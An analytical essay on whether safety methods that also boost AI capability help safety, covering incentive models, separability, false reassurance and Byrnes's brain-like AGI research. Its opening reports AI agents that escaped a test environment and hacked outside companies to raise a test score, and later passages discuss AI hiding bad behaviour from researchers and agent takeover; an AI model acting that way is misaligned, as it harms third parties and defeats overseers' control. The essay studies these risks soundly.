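Developers slowed down briefly in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei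 calls for slower AI race* reports that the pause in training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, lasted a little more than two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards.

Governments caused other delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

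On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

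Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to help build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

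The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not support a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Taken literally, the comparison with the tides is wrong, since these events show that companies can stop training a model for weeks and officials can hold one back. But they give little reason to think that the incentives have weakened. OpenAI released Astra soon after its pause, and the letter's signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", while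 proposing laws that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself.

Lifland (2026), by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations fail, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, so even his plan allows for continued competition.

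AE Studio allowed for such a change. A footnote to its 2024 post says that its conclusions may change with the situation. In early 2025, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, which adapted Rosenblatt's article for alignment researchers, acknowledged that a global pause might become "entirely plausible". The company's position hasn't changed much, though. AE Studio's *Media & writing* summarises a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article with the claim that winning the AI race and making AI safe are the same problem.

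A binding limit on the pace of AI development would change the case for a method that improves both alignment and capability. If regulators limited how capable new models could be each year, and developers would have reached that limit anyway, the method would not bring dangerous AI any closer. If regulators limited only the computing used in training, a more efficient method would let developers build more capable models within the same limit. In either case, a government able to enforce limits could probably also require safety measures that nobody profits from. Such a method would then be less necessary, and under a capability limit it would also be less dangerous.

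### Paying for safety under competition

The claim that developers skip safety measures that slow them down or lose them money is too strong. OpenAI gave up two weeks, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which a safety practice can spread without making any model more capable. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

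Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and he runs a company that benefits from the story. The mechanism also works best for practices that job applicants can see. It would do less for an expensive change deep in the training process that prevents a rare failure years later. He also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

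A more defensible premise is that developers underinvest in safety when it is expensive and outsiders can't see it. Axios describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In a hypothetical example with two laboratories, adopting a safety method costs a laboratory 3 units of profit and reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. That reduction is worth 2 units to each laboratory. If both adopt the method, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 unit. But each can save 3 units by dropping it and loses only 2 units of protection, so neither adopts it and both gain nothing.

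Suppose the method earns 1 unit of profit instead of costing 3. Each laboratory then gains 1 + 2 = 3 units by adopting it, whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other and no government has to enforce an agreement. This is the main advantage of AE Studio's approach, since the method works even if Trump and Xi cannot agree on a slowdown.

### From solar panels to safer AI

AE Studio compares the adoption of these methods to the spread of clean energy. Solar power cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and costs less than $0.30 now, so even people who don't care about the climate buy it. The post mentions Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas that switched to renewable electricity because it was cheaper and more stable in price. In the version for policymakers, Rosenblatt replaced solar power with the F-16, a light fighter whose designers argued for agility over heavy armament.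 Military leaders at first thought this approach was naive, but air forces around the world later bought the aircraft because it performed well.

The solar analogy also shows that adoption may require outside support. The post credits the fall in price to deliberate research, public policy and growing scale. For many years solar power did not pay for itself, and governments subsidized it. Rosenblatt accordingly proposes computing credits, grants and preferential contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods, with no penalty for those that don't. This fits his argument, since a method can need help at first and become profitable later. But until it becomes profitable, developers are responding to the subsidy rather than the method's own advantages.

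Another problem with subsidies is that companies might pass off capability work as safety work to collect them. A commenter on the clean-energy post raised this worry and asked whether the government could tell the difference. AE Studio's own examples suggest that this would be hard. Rosenblatt lists ten papers as evidence that alignment can be a competitive advantage. One reasonable example is Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. But for four of the ten, the core finding he gives is better performance in mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. Training a model to criticise wrong solutions, for instance, made it better at mathematics, which is not obviously alignment unless the word covers every improvement in reasoning.

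Another of the ten averages a model's internal settings from before and after human-feedback training. Rosenblatt says it gave the best balance between keeping the model's original abilities and aligning it. This reduces a positive alignment tax but doesn't make it negative. He also told City Journal that the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with limited computing strongly reinforced the idea of a negative alignment tax. If the term is this broad, methods that qualify are easy to find, but their adoption is little evidence of safety.

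The Center for AI Policy's *You can't win the AI arms race without better alignment* gives a more general reason to expect adoption. It compares a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad and is useless to the country that built it. Alignment would then contribute to power instead of trading off against it. The comparison works for failures that appear immediately. But if a system worked well for two years before causing a disaster, developers would have good reason to keep using it during those two years.

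The argument also depends on having enough time. Solar power took about half a century to become cheap. A commenter on the clean-energy post said the argument assumes nobody will build unaligned superintelligence with current methods soon. AE Studio replied that it was hopeful about having enough time, didn't know whether this was possible, and thought it worth trying. In September 2026 Amodei worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, developers would have to find, test and adopt the method much faster than the world adopted solar power.

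### Taking the capability and leaving the safety

Even if a method improves both alignment and capability, and all the leading developers want it, they may not want all of it. If the parts that improve capability work on their own, developers can use only those, and the method may then improve less safe designs instead of displacing them.

A commenter on AE Studio's 2024 post proposed an agent that reviews its actions before taking them. Checking actions for ethics and checking them for effectiveness require such similar engineering that switching between the two takes almost no extra work. The commenter concluded that the technique has no negative alignment tax of its own and could serve either purpose.

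The following invented results show how the combination can mislead.

| What the agent checks | Tasks completed per 100 | Harmful actions per 100 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Whether the action will work | 75 | 5 | 12 |
| Whether the action is ethical | 58 | 1 | 11 |
| Both | 73 | 1 | 13 |

The whole gain in completed tasks comes from checking whether the action will work. A paper that compared only the first and last rows would miss this, though it would accurately report that its safety method completes 13 more tasks per hundred and prevents four harmful actions. A developer who drops the ethical check completes two more tasks per hundred than one who keeps it, and saves a minute on each task.

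Separability also brings back the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the self-paying method earned a laboratory 1 unit of profit and reduced the risk of disaster by an amount worth 2 units to each side. Now suppose that engineers can strip out the safety part and that the stripped version earns 4 units. The table shows one laboratory's total gain. In the last row, a laboratory that doesn't adopt the full method uses the stripped version.

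| | Both adopt | Only this one adopts | Only the rival adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method costs 3 | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| The method earns 1 | +5 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| The full method earns 1, the stripped version 4 | +5 | +3 | +6 | +4 |

Each number in the last row is 4 higher than the number above it in the first row. Both laboratories are better off than before, but their incentives have not changed, because the full method still leaves a laboratory 3 units worse off than the best alternative. Each does better with the stripped version whatever the other does, so the total benefit to safety is zero.

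AE Studio accepts that a technique like this, which engineers can turn to either purpose, has no inherent negative tax. It distinguishes such techniques from those that improve both alignment and capability "by their very nature", where the capability gain is integral to how they work. It thinks many of the latter are still undiscovered, and imagines one so useful that even "greedy capitalists" would have to build it into their systems. Its best existing example is human feedback, but the purely helpful GPT-4 makes that example doubtful.

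The distinction is a good one, and the argument works only if inseparable techniques exist. Even if they do, adoption by the leading companies would not remove every older design. Axios notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with the leaders and moving advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control. Someone who already has such a model can keep using it after the leading laboratories change theirs.

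### How to tell whether the two come apart

The obvious test is to remove the safety property and see whether the capability gain disappears, using all four versions as in the agent example. If the gain remains, it is separable from the safety property. If it disappears, the result is less conclusive, because researchers who proposed the method for its safety have little reason to look for a way to keep the gain without it, and may not have tried very hard.

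A stronger test would be to pay a different team to recover the capability gain without the safety property, by changing the method or replacing it, and to measure how much that costs. If removing the safety property costs $20 million and would earn a developer only $5 million, the developer will probably leave the method intact, but if it would earn $200 million, somebody will remove it. The separability of the capability gain from the safety property is therefore a matter of degree, and the cost of separating them may fall as other researchers publish better tools. AE Studio has said that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities, which this kind of test could check.

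It also helps to ask what the capability comes from. AE Studio's favourite ideas are meant to give an agent goals that include the interests of others. As a simple model, suppose the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

own(a) + w·others(a)

where own(a) is how far the action serves the agent's original goal, others(a) is the agent's estimate of how far it serves the people affected, and w is the weight it gives to them. To make the estimate, the agent must understand what other people want. This is useful in teaching, negotiation and teamwork. It is also useful in fraud. If engineers set w to zero, the agent still has its understanding of people and no longer has any concern for them. The capability gain is inseparable only if the agent needs a positive w to learn the estimate in the first place, or if the concern itself brings some advantage.

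One possible advantage is trust. AE Studio suggests that people prefer to work with AI they can trust, so a system that cares about others would be worth more. Suppose a joint project earns an agent 10 units if it behaves honestly, 14 if it cheats and nobody notices, and nothing if its partner catches it. With a chance q of being caught, an agent with no concern for others cheats when

14(1 − q) > 10

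that is, when q is below about 29%. If detection is better than that, the selfish agent behaves honestly and earns exactly what a caring one does. If detection is worse, it earns more. Concern for others becomes an advantage only if partners can recognise it in advance and refuse to work with agents that lack it. A method might therefore be separable today and become inseparable once someone develops a reliable way to inspect what an AI system values.

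AE Studio now also makes a more technical version of the adoption argument. The company expects future models to keep learning after release, and it argues that alignment will last only if it also raises capability, because further training will then reinforce it rather than remove it. This version doesn't depend on the developer's decision, but it makes separability more important. If training rewards only performance, it may preserve the agent's understanding of people while gradually reducing w, without anyone deciding to reduce it. Researchers could test this by continuing to train a model for capability alone and measuring how much of the safety property remains.

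Some of the company's work is separable by design. With Anthropic, it developed GRAM, which confines dangerous knowledge to modules that an operator can switch on or off. This could be valuable when a trustworthy developer controls the switch, but it doesn't protect against a developer who wants the dangerous knowledge.

### Better than a method with no capability effect?

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would depend on how else a method could spread. A profitable method looked better in the earlier example because an unprofitable one had only a 10% chance of safety use. If a law raised that chance to 80%, an unprofitable method that saved six months of safety work and had no effect on capability would add 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months to the expected safety margin. A profitable version that brought dangerous AI forward by two months would add at most 6 − 2 = 4 months, even if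 every developer used it for safety.

AE Studio's preference therefore makes most sense when regulation is weak and competition is strong, as has been the case for most of the recent past. In November 2026, Amodei proposed laws that would require testing and auditing. These could make some unprofitable safety work compulsory, but so far they are an outline.

### False reassurance

Even a method that makes AI safer may also do harm if the improvement is only partial, because it may persuade developers that a system is ready when its worst faults remain. The commenter who called human feedback a huge positive tax had this in mind. Researchers who judge alignment by counting recognisably bad actions will find very few after such training, but he thought the count had nothing to do with whether AI would harm society as a whole.

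He suggested looking at effects on society instead. Human feedback can help build an AI that removes spambots (automated accounts that advertise or defraud), but it can also help build more convincing spambots, which he thought was easier. It certainly makes AI more valuable, which encourages companies to produce more of it. He thought a negative alignment tax makes the problem worse, because commercial success and reassurance both increase deployment.

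AE Studio replied that the world is moving towards more powerful AI anyway, so the right comparison is with a world in which companies push ahead without the safety method. The company has since moved much closer to the commenter's view of human feedback. On its 2025 website it called the technique one of several "brittle guardrails masking deeper structural misalignments", and it now says that such methods shape a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model. Yet the clean-energy post uses human feedback as its main example of an alignment method that companies adopted because it was profitable. The example supports the claim that profitable methods spread, but it also shows an entire industry adopting a method that AE Studio itself thinks leaves the main problem unsolved.

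The size of the effect depends on how much deployment grows. Suppose an AI system makes 52 mistakes in every 10,000 tasks, 50 that people notice and 2 that nobody notices until much later. A new method cuts these to 5 and 1. This encourages the developer and the system is more useful, so its use grows from one million tasks a month to five million.

| | Before the method | After the method |
|---|---|---|
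| Tasks per month | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Mistakes people notice | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Mistakes nobody notices | 200 | 500 |

The system has become safer per task in both respects, and the developer sees half as many mistakes as before. But the number of hidden mistakes has grown by a factor of two and a half. Hidden harm increases whenever use grows by a larger factor than the rate of hidden mistakes falls. In this example the rate halved, so hidden harm increases if use more than doubles.

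AE Studio's reply is strong if use would have grown to five million tasks anyway, because without the method there would then have been 1,000 hidden mistakes a month instead of 500. But the objection is strong if visible failures would have made the developer stop and look for the cause, as the events of 2026 suggest they sometimes do. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but it led OpenAI to pause training, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. If a method had prevented that attack but left the same tendencies in more capable agents, developers might not have been warned about them.

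This is a reason to test a method on failures that its designers did not train it to avoid, and to have someone other than the developer interpret the results. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could do some of this, because they would examine both how a company trains its models and how the finished models behave. Developers would still have reason to fix visible failures, since some of them hurt people.

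## Copying how the brain learns and copying what it wants

When a method makes an AI both more capable and more concerned for other people, developers can drop the concern if the capability gain works without it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies innate drives. If he is right, AI developers can learn very different things from the two parts, and whether they can drop a brain-derived method's concern for others may depend on which part the method copies.

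### The two subsystems

Byrnes explains the division in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of an online series he revised in January 2026. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain. It includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the amygdala, the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life, like those of a neural network with random settings, and experience gradually makes them useful.

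The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome builds circuits there for particular jobs, such as raising goosebumps in the cold. When the body is short of food, other circuits produce hunger, reduce fertility and start rewarding the cortex for finding something to eat.

Reward connects the two subsystems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and favours those that score well on a reward function, a rule that turns what happened into a number. The same program can learn chess or Go, depending on its reward function and its data. Byrnes thinks squirrels and humans also have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social status, among many other things. He calls the components of this reward function innate drives. A learner with no drives has no reason to do anything in particular.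 *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

Even a brain with a powerful learner needs innate circuits. For example, a mouse should run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. The visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do it and so can't connect them to an escape response. Mice therefore have a second visual system in the brainstem, with a detector that works without this kind of learning.

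Social feelings are harder to explain, because the steering subsystem doesn't represent concepts like a friend or a debt. Adam Marblestone, a co-founder of the non-profit Convergent Research, describes Byrnes's solution in *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk. Suppose a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of another scientist he admires, though nothing in his brainstem represents "admired scientist". Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Each starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keeps those that improve its predictions. This would let a learned idea trigger an innate reaction, even if the idea didn't exist when humans evolved. Marblestone finds the theory promising but says its details are far from validated.

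Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. His division therefore differs from the discredited theory it resembles, that evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. He expects many evolutionary psychologists to dispute the idea of learning from scratch, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If some of those modules are social, studying the cortex could teach engineers more about human kindness than Byrnes supposes.

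### Which half makes AI more capable

Engineers who understood the brain's learning subsystem could combine it with any reward function, so the knowledge would help with almost any goal. Knowing how the brain produces compassion would mainly help someone who wanted a compassionate AI. Byrnes uses this distinction to sort the possible ingredients of an artificial steering subsystem.

| Ingredient | Examples | Would developers include it by default? |
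|---|---|---|
| Whatever general intelligence requires | Curiosity, perhaps attention to speech | Yes |
| The other human drives | Compassion, guilt, jealousy, hunger | No |
| Drives that no animal has | Increasing a company's bank balance | Yes |

He expects developers to take the shortest route by reverse-engineering the learning subsystem, adding curiosity and then rewarding whatever they want done. An AI with a drive to increase a bank balance would work well until it became clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank. Today a researcher who sees bad behaviour turns the program off, adjusts the reward and tries again. That stops working once an AI can foresee the researcher's response and hide the behaviour.

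The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins accepts a similar division but, as Byrnes paraphrases him, concludes that reverse-engineering the cortex is safe, because a cortex without the older parts of the brain has no goals and is no more dangerous than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to leave the cortex on its own. Hawkins himself expects future AI to have a steering subsystem, so the safety of the cortex alone is little evidence that the finished machine would be safe.

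Byrnes's account weakens the hope that the brain will provide a negative alignment tax. In his view, developers will want the brain's learning algorithm because it is useful, but it doesn't make an AI care about anyone. The social drives might do that, but developers can build powerful AI without them. In terms of the safety margin, research on the learning subsystem has a large c (the time by which it hastens dangerous AI) and an s (the safety work it saves) close to zero. Research on social drives has a small c and perhaps a large s, but commercial appeal does little to raise its a (the chance that the builders of dangerous AI use it for safety).

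Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever face immediate pressure to do the most important alignment research. He hopes instead that when developers see their usual fixes failing, they will look for a better reward function, and that somebody will already have published one. They would have to notice the problem before their AI could hide it.

### The argument for mapping the brain's wiring

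Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, applied the division to connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. His argument has five steps:

1. Understanding the cortex's learning algorithm would lead directly to superhuman AGI.
2. It would therefore be safer to understand the social drives first, ideally long before.
3. Neuroscience is currently heading for the opposite order.
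4. Better connectomics would help a great deal with the drives and only slightly with the learning algorithm.
5. Better connectomics would therefore make the safer order more likely.

The order matters because researchers can't use what they learn about compassion to design an AI that already exists and has escaped control. Suppose they will understand the learning algorithm in 10 years, need another 2 to turn it into AGI, and will understand the social drives in 16. If the drives are the only missing piece of safety work, the safety margin is 12 − 16 = −4 years. If connectomics let them understand the drives by year 9 and the algorithm by year 9.5, AGI would arrive after 11.5 years and the margin would be 11.5 − 9 = +2.5 years. If a breakthrough in cortical research instead let them understand only the algorithm 4 years sooner, the margin would be 8 − 16 = −8 years.

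These invented figures give an s of 7 years and a c of half a year, so the map breaks even at about a 7% chance that AGI's builders use the knowledge for safety. Such a low threshold would make connectomics a good bet even if most developers ignored the results. But the threshold is low only because s is much larger than c, which is the claim in the fourth step.

For the third step, Byrnes says that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how reward changes the learner, but seldom how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because its structure is fairly uniform.

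That uniformity also supports the fourth step. A wiring map of the cortex would mostly show what an animal has learned, much as a trained network's settings show the result of training and only indirectly how it was trained. Researchers already have a large literature on cortical structure and a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so further maps should add little.

The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, are full of small circuits that do specific things. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand of these groups of neurons and said that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Only some of them matter for kindness, and a map could help researchers decide which to study first.

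Byrnes acknowledges that researchers would still need experiments and a great deal of interpretation to turn a map into an explanation, and that data on chemical signals between neurons would help. He would also prefer human brains to animal ones, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

The spillover wouldn't be zero, either. In the same discussion, a critic of brain emulation thought that publishing a connectome would probably make it easier to copy useful parts of the brain into software, but was unsure how much connectomics alone would contribute to AI. Byrnes answered that if cheaper studies had missed something about a small patch of cortex, a whole-brain map was very unlikely to reveal it. This argument is plausible for the basic circuit but less reassuring about how regions of the cortex work together, which small studies can't show as well.

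Timing is a bigger difficulty. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. In the comments on *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led work on the adult fruit fly's connectome replied that mapping even a whole mouse brain within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. Byrnes has since spoken of a bare-bones human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive between about 2031 and 2051, so the human connectome could easily come too late. He answers that slow work has to start early, and that even a later generation of alignment researchers would need the data.

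Maps of animal brains could come sooner. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that Congress spend $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social instincts: a male and a female mouse, a monogamous prairie vole, a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. Differences between these maps might show which circuits produce bonding or cooperation. New microscopes and software could reduce the cost of a mouse connectome from billions of dollars to about $30 million. Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops this technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio, so both have a professional stake in the plan.

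Some of the benefits they list would also advance AI capabilities. They expect the maps to provide a wiring template for energy-efficient computer chips and the project to train students in brain-inspired AI engineering. Better chips and more AI engineers would make it easier to build an AI system, whatever its motives. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem might avoid some of these capability gains, but it would lose much of the evidence about how those regions train the rest of the brain.

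### Designing a reward function

Since 2023 Byrnes has tried to figure out how the social drives work. In 2024 he published a sketch of a circuit that could produce either compassion or spite, and in 2025 he described two kinds of social reward, one from other people's feelings and one from their approval. Neither is reliably benign. For example, he connects approval with status-seeking as well as with following norms.

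At the end of 2025, he had two rough plans for aligning brain-like AGI. Developers could plant a desirable goal in the system and hope that it survives further learning, or they could give the system a reward function based on human social instincts. He thought both plans had severe problems, and he didn't know whether those problems were solvable. His main worry about the second was that human instincts may produce good behaviour only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. AE Studio's argument from human cooperation has a similar gap. This limitation could make s much smaller than a successful theory of compassion would suggest.

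The January 2026 revision of Byrnes's series, which he summarised in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, lists reward function design as a separate research programme among those he recommends. He rates it four stars out of five, or five if the work focuses on alignment. Existing ideas include rewards for curiosity, small rewards for steps towards a goal, and methods that infer what someone wants from how they behave, and he would like dozens more. He thinks the work should complement the study of human instincts, because current theory can't explain how those instincts produce their effects.

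Byrnes emphasises rewards because a brain-like AGI would keep learning and changing after its designers had finished training it, much as children who move to a distant city may drop the habits their parents taught them. He thinks the AGI's eventual behaviour would depend on its reward function and the real world, and very little on its "childhood". If so, a pleasant character produced by careful training would be weak evidence of lasting alignment.

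The emulation critic in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* thought this research was probably safe and worth doing, but expected it to fail partly because it is safe. The critic argued that to know what an intelligent mind will ultimately do, researchers must understand whether its values stay stable as it reflects and changes itself, which they can't learn without studying how intelligence works. Byrnes replied that people don't demand a guarantee of stable values from future generations, and that a good disposition might be enough for an AI too. The critic answered that future humans will share our values because they are human, while a mind built from scratch lacks that starting point.

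Whether alignment research can avoid helping capability depends partly on who is right. If the critic is right, studying rewards alone saves little of the required safety work, and the research that would save more also reveals how to build AGI. If Byrnes is right, researchers can make progress on motives without working on the learning algorithm. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI on which to test either claim.

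### Marblestone's "sweet lesson"

Marblestone also thinks rewards are the neglected part of the problem, but he emphasises what AI research in general could learn from them. In an essay for Asterisk, he divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and the training signals that determine what it learns. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. He titled the essay in reply to AI's "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with enormous computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones.

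Several findings suggest that much of the brain's innate complexity is in its training signals. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a theory of innate teaching circuits would predict them. Other researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre.

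Songbirds provide the most detailed example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether a note comes closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the song stops changing. The brain therefore calculates a reward from the bird's own memory and adjusts it to the social situation.

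These findings support the idea of elaborate internal teaching better than they support any plan for alignment. They also make learning and steering harder to separate. Marblestone points out that animals get rewards for play and exploration long before the resulting skills become useful, and that these intermediate rewards make it possible to learn the skills within one lifetime. An engineer who understood these rewards might build a faster learner without improving its motives. Studying the steering subsystem may therefore also advance capabilities.

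### Curiosity

Curiosity is the clearest example, since it is innate but useful for almost any task. Suppose a program must make 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and earns a reward only at the end. A program that chooses at random has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of earning it on a given attempt, so it will almost never receive any feedback. Researchers can instead set

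total reward = task reward + β × surprise

where surprise measures how badly the program predicted what it saw and β is the weight it receives. Now every unfamiliar situation brings some reward, and the program has a reason to keep exploring. Researchers needed something like this before their programs could win *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game famous in the field for how rarely it rewards the player.

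Byrnes therefore thinks that AGI probably needs curiosity. He thinks developers could turn it off later, because a well-informed system would seek out new information as a means to its other goals. But curiosity alone might lead a young AI to study patterns in the clouds forever, so he suspects that the AI also needs an innate tendency to attend to people, language or technology. Human newborns seem to have an innate tendency to attend to faces and speech.

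The useful boundary therefore lies within the steering subsystem, between the drives an AI needs to become generally intelligent and those it doesn't. A project on why babies look at faces might explain how affection begins, reveal an easy way to make an AI learn from people, or do both. One way to classify a drive is to remove it and see whether the system still becomes generally intelligent. Researchers can do this with today's programs, but the result might not hold for a more capable design.

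### Understanding people without caring about them

Knowledge of other minds raises a similar problem because it is as useful for fraud as for teamwork. On Byrnes's account, most of this knowledge belongs to the learning subsystem, while the motive to use it kindly comes from the steering subsystem.

Byrnes's main evidence is people he calls high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well, and says they understood language, science and other people, could carry out elaborate plans, and could answer questions about ethics correctly, but weren't motivated by ethics. He adds that people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient without an amygdala, have general intelligence although their social instincts differ greatly. He concludes that social instincts are unnecessary for general intelligence and may not even help with it.

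Sociopaths are good evidence that a mind can be intelligent without ordinary compassion, but weaker evidence that one could become intelligent with no social drives at all. As Byrnes notes, they still have some of these drives, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grow up in a culture built by more cooperative people. An AI that learns from human writing would benefit from this culture too, though, so developers might get the benefits of human cooperation without giving their system any drive to cooperate.

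If so, AE Studio's favoured ideas differ in how well they protect people. Theory of mind would be mostly a capability. Empathy would contribute more to alignment if it includes a reward for other people's welfare, but little if it only means reading their emotions accurately. Even a complete account of human drives could serve bad ends, because those drives include jealousy and spite.

### Copying the whole brain

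Whole-brain emulation means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer closely enough that the simulation behaves as that person would. It would copy both subsystems together, so it should avoid the problem of leaving compassion out. Byrnes thinks emulations could help with a safe transition to AGI. But he expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI without the human drives, and that somebody would probably do so first. If a complete human connectome already existed by then, he hoped that, with enough effort and luck, emulation might arrive a year or two before such an AGI.

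*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will master the many brain features needed for a faithful emulation one at a time. Long before they can copy a person, they will have partial copies that AI companies can enlarge, train and combine with other software. If an emulation needs 20 components, and some 8 of them are enough for a powerful learning algorithm, a project that stops at the fifteenth will have given those companies the algorithm without producing a trustworthy person.

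Researchers may try to fill the gaps with machine learning. The critic thinks this makes matters worse, because training a component to be useful is much easier than making it work like its human counterpart. The result would be more capable and less like the person whose brain it came from. Strict secrecy could prevent others from taking the partial results, but the critic thinks a large project is unlikely to keep its secrets until it is finished.

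A commenter defended emulation by proposing to start with flies, mice and small primates, whose simulated brains would be unlikely to get out of control. The critic answered that somebody else could take the simulated mouse cortex and scale it up. The commenter also doubted that a neuron-level copy would reveal how intelligence works, since researchers can already inspect every activation in an artificial network and have learned little about intelligence from doing so. The objection is fair, but companies have profited from artificial networks without understanding them, and they might profit from a partial brain without understanding it either.

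Byrnes agreed with the critic about projects that aim for full emulation. He was less worried about copying the brain without understanding it, which he thinks is impractical. He noted that even the fastest modern computers can't run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. Engineers would first have to find the logic of the brain's algorithms, and that logic is the dangerous part. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is sceptical for a different reason, arguing that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI and aren't obviously more trustworthy. It concludes that most of their value depends on a global AI moratorium that gives the technology time to mature.

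### If powerful AI doesn't resemble the brain

All this may be irrelevant if developers reach AGI with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind current chatbots. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that AI safety researchers could then learn little from Byrnes's model. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

Byrnes expects LLMs to stall before they reach AGI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which makes them fairly obedient but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. For example, he doesn't expect them to be able to found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Human societies also invented language and science from nothing, which he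 doesn't think any number of LLMs could do. An algorithm that works like the brain could do all of this by definition, so he expects researchers to arrive at one eventually, whether by copying the brain or reinventing its methods.

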